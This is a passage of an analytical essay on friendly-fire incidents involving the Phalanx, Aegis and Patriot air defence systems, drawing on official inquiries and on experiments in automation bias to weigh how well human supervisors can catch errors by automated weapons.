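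On 17 September 1994 the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung was rehearsing for the annual Han Kuang exercise off the island's south-east coast. A civilian contractor's Learjet approached at 250 knots, towing the target. The frigate's Phalanx was supposed to open fire only after the aircraft had passed. It fired 3.9 seconds too early, when the aircraft was about 500 m short of the safe point, and killed all four people on board.

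Investigators for the defence ministry found a series of human errors. The captain feared the gun would fire too late, so he had ordered it set to engage automatically, which bypassed important safety steps. He had not posted a lookout to watch the aircraft, which the investigators considered the most serious error. Nobody was at the remote panel in the Combat Information Center, so the captain could not use its button to break off the engagement. The ship was short of people, and the missile officer, who should have checked on radar what the gun was aiming at, was on the bridge helping to navigate. The weapons officer had asked for reports on the target's track but not the aircraft's, so he was unsure which one the gun had locked on to.

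Radio procedure had also become lax. The pilot was supposed to report that he was overhead and that the ship was clear to fire, and the ship's controller was supposed to repeat the clearance before anyone released the gun. On the day of the accident, the controller told the pilot to prepare to be overhead, and the pilot answered that he was ready. The weapons officer took this as clearance. The crews of the ship and the aircraft had also departed from the standard wording the day before, without harm.

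The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates public bodies, censured the military in March 1995 and gave a different account of how the gun was controlled. According to a translation of the censure, the crew had disregarded the weapon's automatic functions and improperly resorted to manual control. The Control Yuan agreed that nobody had used the remote panel to enforce a ceasefire. It added that the manufacturer's consultant had increased the gun's radar detection range that day at the navy's request.

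The two accounts may describe different steps. An officer who releases the gun by hand after a radio call is controlling it manually in one sense, even if the gun then locks on and fires automatically. But if the Control Yuan meant that the gun was in manual mode throughout, its account contradicts that of the ministry's investigators, and the gun's mode remains uncertain. In both accounts, an officer released the gun before the aircraft was safe.

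The exercise also left the crew less time than usual. The contractor normally used a cable of 13,000 to 15,000 feet, but shortened it to 10,000 feet (about 3 km) because mountains rose close behind the coast and the pilot needed room to turn away. This put the target 24 seconds behind the aircraft instead of 31 to 36, which helps explain the captain's worry about firing late. A Taiwanese legislator and former army general said that the military had replaced other naval guns with Phalanx only three days beforehand.

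The second shootdown happened on 4 June 1996, during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific. A US Navy A-6E attack jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri at 340 knots and 700 feet. The ship's Phalanx gun locked on to the jet, either directly or by following the cable up from the target, and set it on fire. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. A later investigation concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered fire before the jet was outside the gun's engagement area. Officials had first blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, according to The War Zone.

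American and Japanese officials also disagreed about the length of the cable. The Americans said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official told Reuters it was 100 metres. At 340 knots, the target would have trailed the jet by 23 seconds at the first distance and 0.6 seconds at the second. No officer could have timed an order to fit within 0.6 seconds, and a gun that scatters its rounds would have endangered the jet anyway. The American figure is much more plausible, and it is close to the interval off Taiwan.

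The two crews had similar gaps, and both released the gun too soon. There is no good evidence in either case that the radar measured the aircraft's motion wrongly. Off Taiwan, the crew had poor information about which object the gun had locked on to, mostly because the captain had posted nobody to look. The Japanese crew had clear skies, but its officer misjudged when to fire. Both crews also had reason to hurry. The captain of the Cheng Kung was afraid of missing the target, and according to The War Zone, the drill aboard the Yugiri was meant to test how quickly the ship would respond.

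The Yugiri case suggests that requiring a person's order is not enough to protect a friendly aircraft. There is also evidence, from the Cheng Kung case, against using automatic engagement when something friendly has to enter the gun's range before the target does. The difference in deaths probably had more to do with the aircraft than with the control mode, since the A-6 had ejection seats and the Learjet did not.

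### USS Jarrett and the decoys

In the Gulf War, a Phalanx fired at a decoy during a real attack. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi battery launched two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group of American and British ships. The battleship USS Missouri fired chaff to decoy the missiles. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody aboard was hurt. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester engaged the Iraqi missiles with its own longer-range missiles.

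The US Department of Defense describes the gun as operating in an "automatic target-acquisition mode" during the incident. Acquisition means finding a target and locking on to it, which Phalanx also does by itself in manual mode. The phrase therefore doesn't show whether the gun opened fire automatically, although people usually say it did.

Chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so poor information is the natural explanation for the mistake. A person watching the same radar might have made it too, but one who had seen the chaff go up, or heard about it by radio, would have had good reason to hold fire. It is less clear how the chaff passed a test based on speed, since the cloud soon slows to the speed of the wind. The gun may have locked on just after launch, but the public account doesn't cover this.

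The threshold is harder to fault, because missiles were on their way. The gun lacked a restriction on the direction in which it could fire. The Missouri was 2 to 3 nautical miles (3.7 to 5.6 km) away, far outside the gun's effective range and close to the maximum range of its rounds. A blocked sector towards the battleship would have prevented the hits even if the gun had still mistaken chaff for a missile.

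### USS Vincennes

Longer-range missile systems give their crews more time and more information than Phalanx. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had both on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military jets also used. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, believed an F-14 fighter was coming to attack him and authorised the shot.

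The Navy's formal inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data that the ship's Aegis system had recorded.

| | What the system recorded | What members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots shortly before the shot | Faster, and increasing |
| IFF reply | A code of the type civilian aircraft use | A military code that the crew associated with F-14s |

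According to the inquiry, the IFF error probably occurred because an operator had left the equipment set to query the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The inquiry found no fault in the system that would explain the crew's reports of the aircraft's height. The displays made it harder to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, because the large screens showed its position and heading but not its height. An operator had to read the height as a number on a smaller screen and compare one reading with the next.

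The crew's expectation of an attack probably explains the rest of the error. Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark in the Gulf a year earlier, intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a fight. After the first report of an F-14, people fitted later information to the attack they expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment." The captain of the frigate USS Sides, who was following the same aircraft from nearby, later wrote that he had judged it not to be a threat.

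The main failure was therefore in judgement, although the captain also had a low threshold for firing after the attack on Stark and only minutes to act. This is the clearest case here in which a machine recorded the facts correctly and people got them wrong. A computer that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner. Automatic fire would not necessarily have been safer that morning, however, because correct readings of height and speed do not settle whether to fire. The crew chose which facts mattered, and officers would have had to make that choice beforehand and write it into an automatic rule. The same choice would not have arisen for a close-in gun, since the airliner was miles outside its range.

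### USS Gettysburg

The crew of the Vincennes disbelieved good data, but 36 years later the crew of another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, trusted equipment that was not working. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the ship fired two longer-range missiles at two F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew thought the jets were Houthi anti-ship missiles. The first jet's two aviators ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one to two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also tracked a third American jet as a target but did not fire at it.

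The Navy released a redacted, 152-page investigation a year later, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of it. In the weeks before the shootdown, the ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. On the evening of the shootdown, Link 16 was down for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the ship fired, but the crew on watch wrongly believed that both systems were working properly and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

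Other sources of information were weak too. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its main radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. Some of the IFF trouble came from software that other ships also used. One naval officer told TWZ that it was "not just a cruiser issue", and another said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. This supports Scharre's warning about errors that a whole fleet shares, although here the faulty software gave wrong information to people who then made the decision themselves.

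The missing IFF replies mattered so much because of the threshold for firing. Fabey notes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones. According to an unofficial commentary, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, the warning level then in force required ships to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The final check under such an order is usually IFF. If IFF fails to mark a share f of friendly aircraft, and other checks catch a share b of those, the ship fires at f × (1 − b) of friendly aircraft. If f rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, wrongful engagements become a hundred times as frequent, with b and the order unchanged.

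The investigators nonetheless mostly blamed judgement. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and also faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

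That finding is compatible with the list of broken equipment, because the group as a whole had the information but too little of it reached the captain. The plan for that night's air defence had gone out without full approval and only to some units. After the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders sent strike jets to defend the group instead, and the captain was so surprised that he called his superiors to object. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists among the causes a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a decision that looked wrong.

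An automatic system with the same inputs would probably not have saved the jets. It would have had the same gaps in IFF and Link 16, and under the same order it would have treated an unmarked contact as hostile. An alarm that told the crew IFF was down might have helped, as might a rule that raised the threshold when it was. Either would work whether a person or a computer made the final decision.

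The case also weakens the earlier calculation's assumption that, in manual mode, losing one friendly aircraft reveals the mistake and prevents the next. The Gettysburg launched its second missile about a minute after the first. A voice on the radio had called "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's legal adviser had noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile. The officer in charge of the group's watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. If N aircraft arrived a minute apart and a crew took five minutes to act on news of the error, it could fire at several of them before it stopped.

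### Other recent cases

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen misidentified an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea and fired at it. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to an article on Ubirata Online.

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six aviators survived. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles by mistake. It was not clear whether the American jets were transmitting IFF. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (September 2026) reports that the Congressional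 Research Service lists all three as losses to friendly fire. No official finding on why the pilot fired appears to be public.

Central Command has since begun another inquiry, into the crash of an American F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Investigators are considering whether friendly fire brought it down, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The article does not identify who might have fired.

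### Why the cases don't give a rate

Counting these incidents does not show whether people or machines misidentify more often. People gave the order to fire on Vincennes, Gettysburg and Yugiri, and fired the missiles over Kuwait, while automatic engagement reportedly played a part on Cheng Kung and perhaps on Jarrett. But crews and pilots make most firing decisions in air defence, so they would have most of the accidents even if they were more reliable than machines. Calculating an error rate would require the number of friendly aircraft that came within reach under each kind of control, which no navy publishes.

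The Red Sea figures illustrate the problem. The Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, according to a chart in the investigation that Marine Corps Times describes. That number shows how often ships had a reason to fire at an enemy, so comparing it with the two jets that Gettysburg fired at doesn't give the chance of hitting a friend. That chance depends on how often friendly aircraft flew past, which around a carrier must be thousands of times a year, mostly on quiet days when nobody was close to firing.

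Mistakes that end in a shot also become public far more often than mistakes someone catches. If an operator checks a contact again and holds fire, his ship may never report it. The third jet that Gettysburg tracked was missing from the military's first announcement and became known through the investigation. This underreporting probably makes human checks look worse than they are. Automatic guns, in turn, look somewhat safer than they are, because crews seldom leave them in automatic mode when friendly forces are near, so the guns have few chances to err.

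The cases do suggest that people and machines make different kinds of errors. A rule that identifies threats by their motion fails when a friendly craft moves like a threat. People under attack may see what they expect, as on Vincennes, or trust a display that has stopped working, as on Gettysburg. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved both kinds of failure.

### Guns that learn to recognise drones

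Some newer guns use machine learning to recognise drones. Developers train a program on thousands of labelled camera images or radar echoes, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The program then gives each new contact a score, and the gun treats the contact as a drone if the score is above a set value. The trade-off between missed drones and wrongful shots is therefore the same as before.

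A trained program may have better information than Phalanx's motion test, which ignores a contact's shape. The program can use the outline of a wing or the flicker that spinning rotors add to a radar echo. These cues could distinguish a slow drone from a helicopter or a large bird, which speed alone often cannot. This would increase d in the table above, and the gun could miss fewer drones without firing at more friendly aircraft.

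No one outside the companies and armed forces concerned knows whether it does so in practice. No false-alarm rate from a 2025 or 2026 trial of such a gun appears to be public. A count of drones shot down does not measure false alarms, because a gun that fired at everything in the sky would also hit many drones.

Even a published rate could mislead. Suppose a program correctly flags 95 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everything else. If 10 hostile drones and 1,000 birds and friendly aircraft fly past, it flags 9 or 10 of the drones and about 10 of the others, so about half its alarms are false. A low error rate per picture can also mean frequent false alarms. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 pictures is about one an hour.

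Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring the program to reach the same result on several pictures in a row. But a gull that looks like a drone in one picture will probably look like one in the next, because the bird, the light and the program are the same. Three matching results would make a false alarm almost impossible only if the errors were independent.

Recognising an aircraft's type is also not enough to establish whose it is. A program trained only to recognise drones would have accepted the Reaper that Hessen fired at as a target, while one that could identify the model would have rejected it, since the Houthis fly no Reapers. Identifying the model might also have helped over Kuwait. A former fighter pilot quoted by NDTV said that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. Small commercial drones are more difficult, because both sides in a war may buy the same model.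 The gun then again depends on IFF, a flight schedule or a person who knows where the friendly drones are.

A learned program is also prone to failing in conditions that its training did not cover. Sea spray, dusk or a drone with an unusual wing could lower its scores for real threats or raise them for harmless objects. An engineer can tell in advance from the three published conditions of Phalanx's threat test which contacts will cause trouble, but can't tell this from the learned program's internal numbers. Retraining the program on new drones may also change how it scores old ones, so earlier test results no longer fully apply.

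Testing can narrow the uncertainty, but only with a great many passes by friendly aircraft. If each pass has a probability p of causing a false alarm, the probability of seeing none in n independent passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A trial of 100 friendly passes with no false alarm therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes without a false alarm.

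A navy could record 30,000 passes by friendly aircraft by running the program on ships at sea, disconnected from the weapon, and logging every contact it would have engaged. Ten ships that each saw 50 friendly aircraft a day would need 60 days. The passes would have to vary, because repeated passes by the same jets in the same clear weather aren't independent tests.

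## Whether a supervisor can stop a wrong shot

Testing can make a gun's mistakes rare but can't eliminate them. If a gun in automatic mode begins to engage a friendly aircraft, the last protection is a supervisor who notices and stops it. No navy appears to have published a study of how well supervisors of close-in guns do this. The best evidence comes from Patriot, the US Army's longer-range system, which fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and British and American investigators closely examined what the crews had seen and done.

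Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of the Patriot shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, which work much like Phalanx's manual and automatic modes. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, an option that gun crews lack.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both airmen.

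The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the false classification to very broad criteria. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile, and its programmers had set the criteria to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

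An IFF reply would still have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, although ground crew had found its encrypted IFF working before the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to check for it.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The crew also had a poor view of the wider situation because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters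 only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

American investigators put more weight on the failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that they found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the British findings, and it makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on supervision, because a crew that followed procedures had a full minute and still didn't catch the mistake.

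It isn't entirely clear which mode the battery was in. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley discusses the shootdown as a failure of automatic operation. In either mode, the crew could have used the minute to question the classification.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers in standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers in standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

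The safeguard failed on 2 April, when Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18 that CNA discusses. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

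Before the change, making a launcher ready had been an ordinary preparation. Once the launchers were in standby, it was the only step left between the computer's decision and a launch, but the director seems to have still thought of it as a preparation. The battery could not fire without a human order, and the director gave that order without intending to fire.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. The official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits Hawley's account better, since it describes the centre ordering the battery to "launch status" and violating the proper procedures for doing so.

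The operators were confident partly because two batteries had reported the same missile. According to the Washington Post, the first battery notified the command centre, and a second battery closer to the front reported a missile seconds later. But the second report was weak confirmation of the first if the same source of interference had misled both radars.

Hawley says that electromagnetic interference caused the false track. He thinks there was no missile and the radar had not simply mistaken the jet for one. In his account, the interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found the F/A-18. According to the newspaper's report of the official summary, the batteries misidentified the jet itself. If Hawley is right, checking the track by IFF could have misled the crew further, because there may have been no aircraft at that position to reply. The television station CBS-11 reported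 in 2004 that Patriot radars had shown hundreds of false missile tracks during the war.

After the launch, the director could in principle have aborted the missiles. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand because he had not done so, but Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. NBC News reported that, according to the pilot's father, the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, work out that the track was false and get an abort order to the battery. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

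### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the war and criticised the unreliable IFF system and the poor exchange of information between air defence units. It also found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war the crews were fighting. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

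Two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged were friendly jets. With 60 batteries in the area, though, Patriot radars may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, the two shootdowns amount to one error per million opportunities. Few supervisors would ever see such an error in training or on duty, and most would have good reason to think the system was infallible. A crew member who knew only that error rate would greatly underestimate the chance that a particular engagement was a mistake.

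The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none caused damage or deaths. Automatic operation may have contributed to that result as well as to the shootdowns.

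The military's next precaution made batteries more likely to fail to fire at a real missile. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No more missiles came after the order, but Hawley says there was often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war.

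### Why the crews did not step in

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people do this badly. Watching a reliable machine for hours is tiring, and attention lapses when nothing happens. A supervisor who has not been following events must then find out what the system is doing before deciding whether to stop it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had only a minute, and they had to use part of it to catch up.

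Long periods without an error built trust and encouraged people to skip checks. Hawley says the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very pleased with Patriot, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced the experience and training of its crews.

Crews trained largely by rote drill. They qualified for duty once they could carry out a fixed sequence quickly, and they got much less practice in deciding whether the computer was wrong. Hawley argues that this left operators, like the software, able to handle familiar cases but likely to fail in unfamiliar ones, when a supervisor was most needed.

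The origins of Patriot's software made such cases likely. An engineer told Hawley that the designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little friendly traffic at that altitude, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. The Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode, but began relying on it when Iraq fired ballistic missiles in 1991. Crews could turn the mode on or off, but had few ways to influence individual decisions while it was on.

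Hawley calls the result the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The machine works well enough that people have little to do and lose practice, but they still have to step in on the rare cases it can't handle. The problem would disappear only if the machine needed no help at all. Making it somewhat more reliable can make the supervisor's job harder, because rarer errors leave the supervisor less ready for them.

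Hawley says he warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, and that a member of the later investigation told him the paper had predicted what happened. The original was unpublished and the published version dates from 2005, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the prediction was. His explanation doesn't depend on the prediction, though, because the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that crews had learned to trust the system. The two were not fully independent, since British and American investigators shared evidence and the Board received briefings on the investigations, but neither had an obvious reason to favour Hawley's theory.

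It is harder to say how far the explanation applies to Phalanx. A Patriot crew watches a large area full of aircraft, while a Phalanx operator watches a few kilometres around one ship. This should make the operator's job easier, but it also makes recommendations to fire rare, so it is harder to stay alert for them.

### Hawley's three conditions

Hawley thinks highly automated air defence can be prudent under three conditions. The first is that users accept that the system makes mistakes. They should build trust gradually, from experience, and learn which situations warrant it. A gun crew might reasonably trust Phalanx against a fast missile over open water but distrust it near a coast or when a helicopter is due.

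Crews also need expertise, which takes long, hands-on training with difficult cases. For a gun crew, these might include a friendly jet on a missile-like course, a failed transponder, or a false track that two sensors report. Hawley notes that the extreme situations in which people have to intervene are hard to reproduce in a simulator.

Hawley's third condition is that military developers try out prototypes with experienced operators and redesign the system when problems appear. Developers usually set the requirements at the start and test the weapon with operators near the end, when there is little time or money to change it. If crews had rehearsed the standby arrangement before using it in Iraq, someone might have noticed what an order to make launchers ready would do in automatic mode.

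After 2003, the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He thought that training was still too short and that the Army moved soldiers on before they became proficient.

He nonetheless accepts a high degree of automation against a saturation attack of ballistic missiles. An operator who had to approve each shot would be overwhelmed, and so might a supervisor who intervened too often. A supervisor can also do harm by stopping correct shots. Suppose a supervisor had reviewed all eleven Patriot engagements of 2003 and had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly stopping each of the nine shots at real missiles. That would have prevented 0.9 successful engagements on average. To prevent as many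 wrongful engagements, the supervisor would have needed at least a 45 per cent chance of stopping each of the two shots at friendly jets. A distrustful supervisor who stopped many shots at random would therefore do more harm than good.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias can take two forms. In automatic mode, a supervisor may fail to intervene because nothing on the panel indicates a problem. In manual mode, an operator may order fire because the panel recommends it. Experiments have mostly examined cases like the second.

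Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned which features distinguished their own side's aircraft from an adversary's and did five practice rounds. They then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers varied whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in training, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

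Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance that they would change it was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. Participants also deferred more often in the harder rounds.

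These figures measure how often people changed their answers, which wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The participants also did hardly better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, so many had good reason to prefer someone else's judgement. A trained operator should have less reason to do so. But participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a Phalanx operator may first notice a contact when the panel recommends firing at it. The experiment may therefore underestimate how strongly such a recommendation influences an operator.

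Horowitz and Kahn wanted a large international sample because earlier research, including work by Mary Cummings in 2004, had often studied only pilots, only a few people, or automation without AI. Their participants were still civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 participants of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university.

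The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested, but the level of testing made almost no difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the civilians followed wrong advice from AI in 9 per cent of the trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be one reason.

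The cadets were much better at the task, however, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent. People who are usually right have less reason to change their minds, whatever they think of AI. The cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference. The experience of the Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to trust their system, suggests that military training can also have the opposite effect.

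No experiment on air defence operators appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Neither of these studies tested hours of watching, real danger or an automatic weapon that fires unless someone stops it. They support the idea that people sometimes follow bad advice even when they could check it, but they can't show how often a gun crew would do so.

Reliable equipment may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A gun whose recommendations are almost always correct is safer in itself, but its operator may be less likely to catch the rare mistake. Operators can also make the opposite error, rejecting correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and classify the Vincennes shootdown as an example.

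### Control in name only

If supervisors rarely have the time, knowledge or alertness to intervene, their presence can give a false impression of control. Bode and Watts (2021) make this argument about air defence in general in *Meaning-less Human Control*, for which they catalogued 28 systems with automated features and examined well-known failures. By Bode's summary, decades of developing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations where forces use them. Governments that point to existing air defences as examples of acceptable control may therefore be setting the standard too low. A summary by the study's co-publisher, Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems.

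Hawley, who worked for the Army, similarly argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he says nobody ever clearly defined this requirement. In practice, officials considered it met if someone was sitting at the control station.

Bode and Watts chose prominent failures, so their study can't show how often supervisors succeed. Their argument is more convincing as a warning against treating an override as proof of control.

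### What a late stop order costs

Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second at aircraft, so if a supervisor orders it to stop 1.5 seconds after the first round, it has already fired about 110. The next table gives the number fired for other delays and how many of those rounds have already reached a target 1.5 km away, assuming a flight time of 1.35 seconds, which ignores air drag.

| Delay after the first round | Rounds fired | Rounds that have already travelled 1.5 km |
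|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s (pressing a button at an expected signal) | about 20 | none |
| 1.5 s | about 110 | about 10 |
| 3 s | about 225 | about 125 |
| 9 s (the aircrew's decision over Serbia) | about 675 | about 575 |

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, about 100 rounds are still in the air when the gun stops. If the gun fires in bursts of 100 rounds, the order to stop would come after the first burst had ended and could only prevent the next one. Any delay in the gun's own response would add rounds.

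A supervisor can do much more before the gun opens fire. If the gun starts tracking at 8 km and fires at 2 km, a jet flying at 250 knots takes about 47 seconds to cover those 6 km, while a subsonic missile takes about 20 seconds. Slow friendly aircraft therefore give a supervisor more time than most missiles do. That time helps only if the panel shows what the gun is tracking from the start and someone is watching it, and on the Cheng Kung nobody was at the remote panel.

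Even this longer period is shorter than the minute the Patriot crew had before hitting the Tornado, so a supervisor needs to know beforehand which friendly aircraft are nearby.

### Whether manual mode escapes the problem

Manual mode should help if supervisors fail because they give stop orders too late, since the gun can't fire until the operator agrees. But an operator who approves every recommendation provides no check and only adds a delay.

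Suppose the operator does nothing in a share s of engagements, because of inattention or absence, and follows the computer without checking in a share f. In the rest, the operator checks the contact, and for simplicity we assume every check is correct and in time. When a friendly aircraft passes the threat test, an automatic gun fires at it in a share s + f of cases, and a manual gun in a share f. When the contact is a missile, the automatic gun always fires, while the manual gun fails to fire in a share s of cases.

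With s = 0.2 and f = 0.5, automatic mode fires at 70 per cent of the friendly aircraft that pass the test and manual mode at 50 per cent, but manual mode also leaves 20 per cent of missiles unopposed. Blindly following the computer does equal harm in both modes. The modes differ only when the operator does nothing, which causes a wrongful engagement in automatic mode and a missed engagement in manual mode. Better vigilance would therefore reduce the difference between the modes, and less automation bias would make both safer.

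An operator who always follows the computer may delay firing by only about a second, the time it takes to press the button. That delay matters mainly against several missiles or a supersonic one.

A navy can try to reduce f by having operators form their own view first. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that worked best against automation bias made users verify a machine's output independently. On a ship, operators might mark each known friendly aircraft on their display before the gun evaluates it, so that a later recommendation to fire at that aircraft would clearly conflict with the mark. This would take little time on a quiet day, but during an attack operators might not keep the marks up to date, and a wrong mark could keep the gun from firing at a missile.

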